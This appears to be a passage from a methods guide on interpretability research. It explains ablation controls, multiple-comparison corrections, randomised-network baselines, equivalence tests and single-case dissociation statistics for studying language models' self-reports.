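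Even the most thoroughly studied circuit seems to have backups that are missing from the list of known ones. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads that their search ranked highest, the lead fell by 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups. The two sets share only four heads. The researchers also tested whether the documented circuit is complete by removing the name movers twice, once with every head outside the circuit ablated and once in the whole model. If the circuit contained everything that responds to the removal, the loss should be the same both times, but the two losses differed by 0.30 logits. The difference was 0.47 when the known backups were left out of the circuit, and fell to 0.24 when the eight heads from the search were put in their place.

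A small difference does not prove completeness, however. Another method, which picks heads with large effects in the damaged model, reduced the difference to 0.18. But removing those heads along with the name movers changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much as removing the known backups did. The method had probably selected heads that matter for many things.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying problem as one of identifiability, that is, whether the possible observations are enough to single out one explanation. The mechanism may not have a definite location, even though a given ablation has a definite, measurable effect. If either of two pathways is enough to produce the model's behaviour, an explanation that mentions only the first fits that behaviour as well as one that mentions only the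 second.

An experimenter can still make a useful claim about independence by stating its limits. For example, the claim could be that removing certain heads changed the report by less than 0.2 logits on the questions tested, whether they were removed alone or together with each of the 50 likeliest backups. Others can check this claim, and a newly discovered backup could overturn it. Saying that the report does not depend on those heads would be too strong.

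### Controls that have changed conclusions

If a model does worse after a part is removed, this may only show that removing any part of that size does harm, not that this particular part mattered. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a control can matter. AlKhamissi had led earlier work on language-selective units, which found mixed results for reasoning about other people's beliefs and for hard reasoning. The new experiments extended the search to eleven language models and five that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters.

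To look for units related to beliefs, the researchers compared the models' activity on ten stories about a person with a false belief and ten about an outdated photograph. To look for units related to mathematics, they compared activity on hard and easy arithmetic. They then zeroed 1% of a model's units, choosing the highest-ranked, the lowest-ranked or a random set. They repeated the random choice 15 times for each model.

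Across the benchmarks, zeroing the highest-ranked units did not reduce performance significantly more than the controls did. On a set of mathematics problems, zeroing the *lowest*-ranked units did significantly more damage than zeroing either the highest-ranked or random units. On all three tests of reasoning about beliefs, zeroing the mathematics units reduced performance more than zeroing the belief units. Someone who had zeroed only the top mathematics units and tested only mathematics might well have reported finding the model's mathematics system.

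Low-ranked units can still be active. For example, an entry of the residual stream can be strongly negative, so setting it to zero is a large change. This is a reason to match control parts for the damage caused by removing them as well as for their number, as Gong and colleagues did with their control sets of heads. For a self-report, the damage to match is the harm to predictions on ordinary text.

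Experimenters should also compare zero, mean and resample ablation to control for the type of ablation. The best check is to disturb the model in a quite different way. Ahmad and colleagues changed how strongly certain weights pass on each direction of their input, using a perturbation optimised without true-or-false labels. The same later parts of the model responded as when the team swapped the core neurons' values.

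The simplest control is to ask other questions with the same answer format. If an ablation makes a model answer "No" to "Do you know the story of Cinderella?", the experimenter should also ask yes-or-no questions about the world, about invented stories, and about what somebody else knows. Questions about somebody else's knowledge are especially useful. If a prompt describes a girl who has heard the story many times and the damaged model answers that she doesn't know it, the damage has probably affected the idea of knowing, or the word "yes", rather than self-knowledge in particular. Ferrara's sham runs and random perturbations served as similar controls for reports of altered activations.

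### Dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the usual analysis of the time, the signal in some parts of its brain seemed related to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested thousands of places without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some passed by chance.

A search through a model's heads has the same problem. If an experimenter tests each of 1,600 heads at the 5% level and none affects the report, about 80 will still appear to affect it by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.00003. Another remedy, often more sensitive, is to test the selected heads on new questions. Choosing the parts in advance also helps. Ahmad and colleagues picked their later parts from the weights alone and fixed the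 list before running the graded interventions.

Méloux and colleagues describe interpretability's own version of the dead salmon, in which many methods produce convincing findings even in networks with random weights. Their direct remedy is to run the whole method on randomised networks too, though they think this leaves the deeper problem of identifiability unsolved. If the score on the trained network is $T$ and the experimenter has $B$ randomised networks, then

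$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks scoring at least } T}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level. This test was applied to probes of BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was favourable did much better than chance at every layer, but the test couldn't distinguish the trained network from the randomised ones at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers, so the control doesn't reject everything.

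A network with random weights can't answer questions about itself, so it is a better control for probes than for ablations of a self-report. For ablations, the closest equivalent is shuffling the labels. Suppose an experimenter searches for heads whose removal harms the model's ability to tell known questions from unknown ones. The experimenter can shuffle which questions count as known, repeat the entire search, and see how large an effect it finds by chance.

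### "No significant change" is not "no change"

The localizer experiment also shows why negative results need careful interpretation. With eleven models, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it is at least about 0.9 of a standard deviation, so the top units could have mattered somewhat more than random ones without producing a significant result. This problem does not affect the finding that the lowest-ranked units did *more* damage on mathematics.

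*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, almost all of which based the claim only on a non-significant result. Such a result may just mean that the experiment was too small. An experiment on a sample can show that an effect is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero. The experimenter decides in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, then tests whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction.

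For an ablation, the quantity to test could be the change in the lead of "Yes" over "No", measured on the same questions before and after. Write $M$ for the average change, $N$ for the number of questions, and $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$ for the lower and upper bounds. Lakens gives the test for paired measurements as

$$t_L = \frac{M - \Delta_L}{s/\sqrt{N}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{M - \Delta_U}{s/\sqrt{N}}, \qquad s = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2},$$

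where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the lead before and after the ablation, and $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of leads.

Suppose the bounds are −0.2 and 0.2 logits, the lead has a standard deviation of 2 both times, and the correlation is 0.92. Then $s = \sqrt{4 + 4 - 7.36} = 0.8$. With 400 questions and an average change of −0.05, the standard error is $0.8/20 = 0.04$, so $t_L = 0.15/0.04 = 3.75$ and $t_U = -0.25/0.04 = -6.25$. At the 5% level, $t_L$ has to be above about 1.65 and $t_U$ below about −1.65. Both are, so the experimenter can reject an average change of 0.2 logits or more in either direction. This is equivalent to the 90% confidence interval lying entirely between the bounds.

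The next table keeps $s$ at 0.8 and shows the four possible outcomes.

| Questions | Average change | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Change of 0.2 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.05 | −0.32 to 0.22 | No | No |
| 400 | −0.05 | −0.12 to 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 2,500 | −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 400 | −0.30 | −0.37 to −0.23 | Yes | No |

The first two experiments both showed "no significant change", but only the second is evidence that the report survived. In the third, the change is real but too small to matter. Using the same 400 questions both times gives a standard error of 0.04. With two separate sets of 400, it would be 0.14, and the second experiment would be inconclusive. If the true change is zero, about 140 paired questions give an 80% chance of passing this test.

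The conclusion depends on the bounds. *Making 'null effects' informative* uses the example of patients who mark their back pain on a 100-millimetre line. They begin to say that they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" when the difference is roughly 9 millimetres. For a self-report, the bounds can be scaled to the intact model's answers. If its lead for "Yes" is 4 logits on stories it knows and −1 on stories it doesn't, a bound of 0.2 is 4% of the 5-logit difference. When there is no other basis for a bound, Lakens recommends the smallest effect that the experimenter has the resources to detect.

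A model that reads the same prompt twice produces almost exactly the same logits, so the experimenter knows the change on each tested question and needs statistics only to generalize to other questions. Large changes can still average out to nearly zero. If an ablation raises the lead by 1 logit on half the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average change is zero, and with enough questions the ablation will pass the test even though the lead changed on every question. The experimenter should therefore also set a bound on the average size of the change, regardless of direction.

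### One lesion as a single patient

Neuropsychologists conventionally diagnose a dissociation in a single patient when the patient is impaired on one task and within normal limits on another. Crawford and Garthwaite (2005), in *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, tested stricter criteria, which also require the difference between the patient's two standardised scores to be unusual compared with the differences among healthy controls. In the simulations, the conventional criteria often misclassified healthy controls as having a dissociation, while the stricter criteria seldom did.

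The reason is easy to see with numbers. John Crawford's method compares one patient's score $x$ with $n$ controls by calculating

$$t = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the controls' average and standard deviation. With 20 controls, a score counts as impaired at the 5% level if it is about 1.8 standard deviations below average. A patient 1.9 below on one task and 1.6 below on the other would meet the conventional criteria. But the two scores are only 0.3 apart. If the tasks correlate at 0.5 among controls, the difference between two standardised scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.5} = 1$, so a gap of 0.3 is completely ordinary.

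Researchers have used such criteria to study a form of self-knowledge. *Memory monitoring and memory control in chronic stroke patients* compared each patient with 20 controls to look for dissociations between memory and metamemory, which covers people's monitoring and control of their own memory.

An experimenter can use matched random lesions as controls, since a language model has no healthy population to compare it with. Suppose 200 such lesions reduce correct answers by 20 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and reduce the accuracy of the model's reports by 12 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The two losses correlate at 0.5. The lesion of interest reduces answers by 32 points and reports by 8, so its loss is 2 standard deviations above average for answers and 0.8 below average for reports. The gap of 2.8 is large, because at a correlation of 0.5 the difference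 between the two standardised losses has a standard deviation of 1. The experimenter can also count the control lesions with a gap at least as large. If there is one among the 200, the formula for randomised networks gives $p = 2/201$, or about 0.01.

*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that only the unusual gap between tasks is logically necessary, and that dropping the other requirements makes real dissociations easier to detect. That seems right if the question is whether damage affected two things differently, because "within normal limits" is another conclusion drawn from a non-significant result. But in the invented example, the lesion still lowered the reports' accuracy by 8 points. To claim that self-knowledge survived the damage, the experimenter would also have to show equivalence with the intact model, and an 8-point drop would fail an equivalence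 test with any sensible bound.

Comparing one case with a group also puts a hard upper limit on an experiment's power to detect a deficit, according to World Wide's seminar abstract *Statistical Power*. If a deficit averages 2 standard deviations and the cut-off is the lowest 5% of controls, a test will detect it only 64% of the time, even with unlimited controls, because the patient's own score varies too. Unlike a neurologist, who can't reproduce a stroke in a second patient, an experimenter can lesion the same part of a language model at several strengths and with several kinds of ablation, then look for a matching part in other models.
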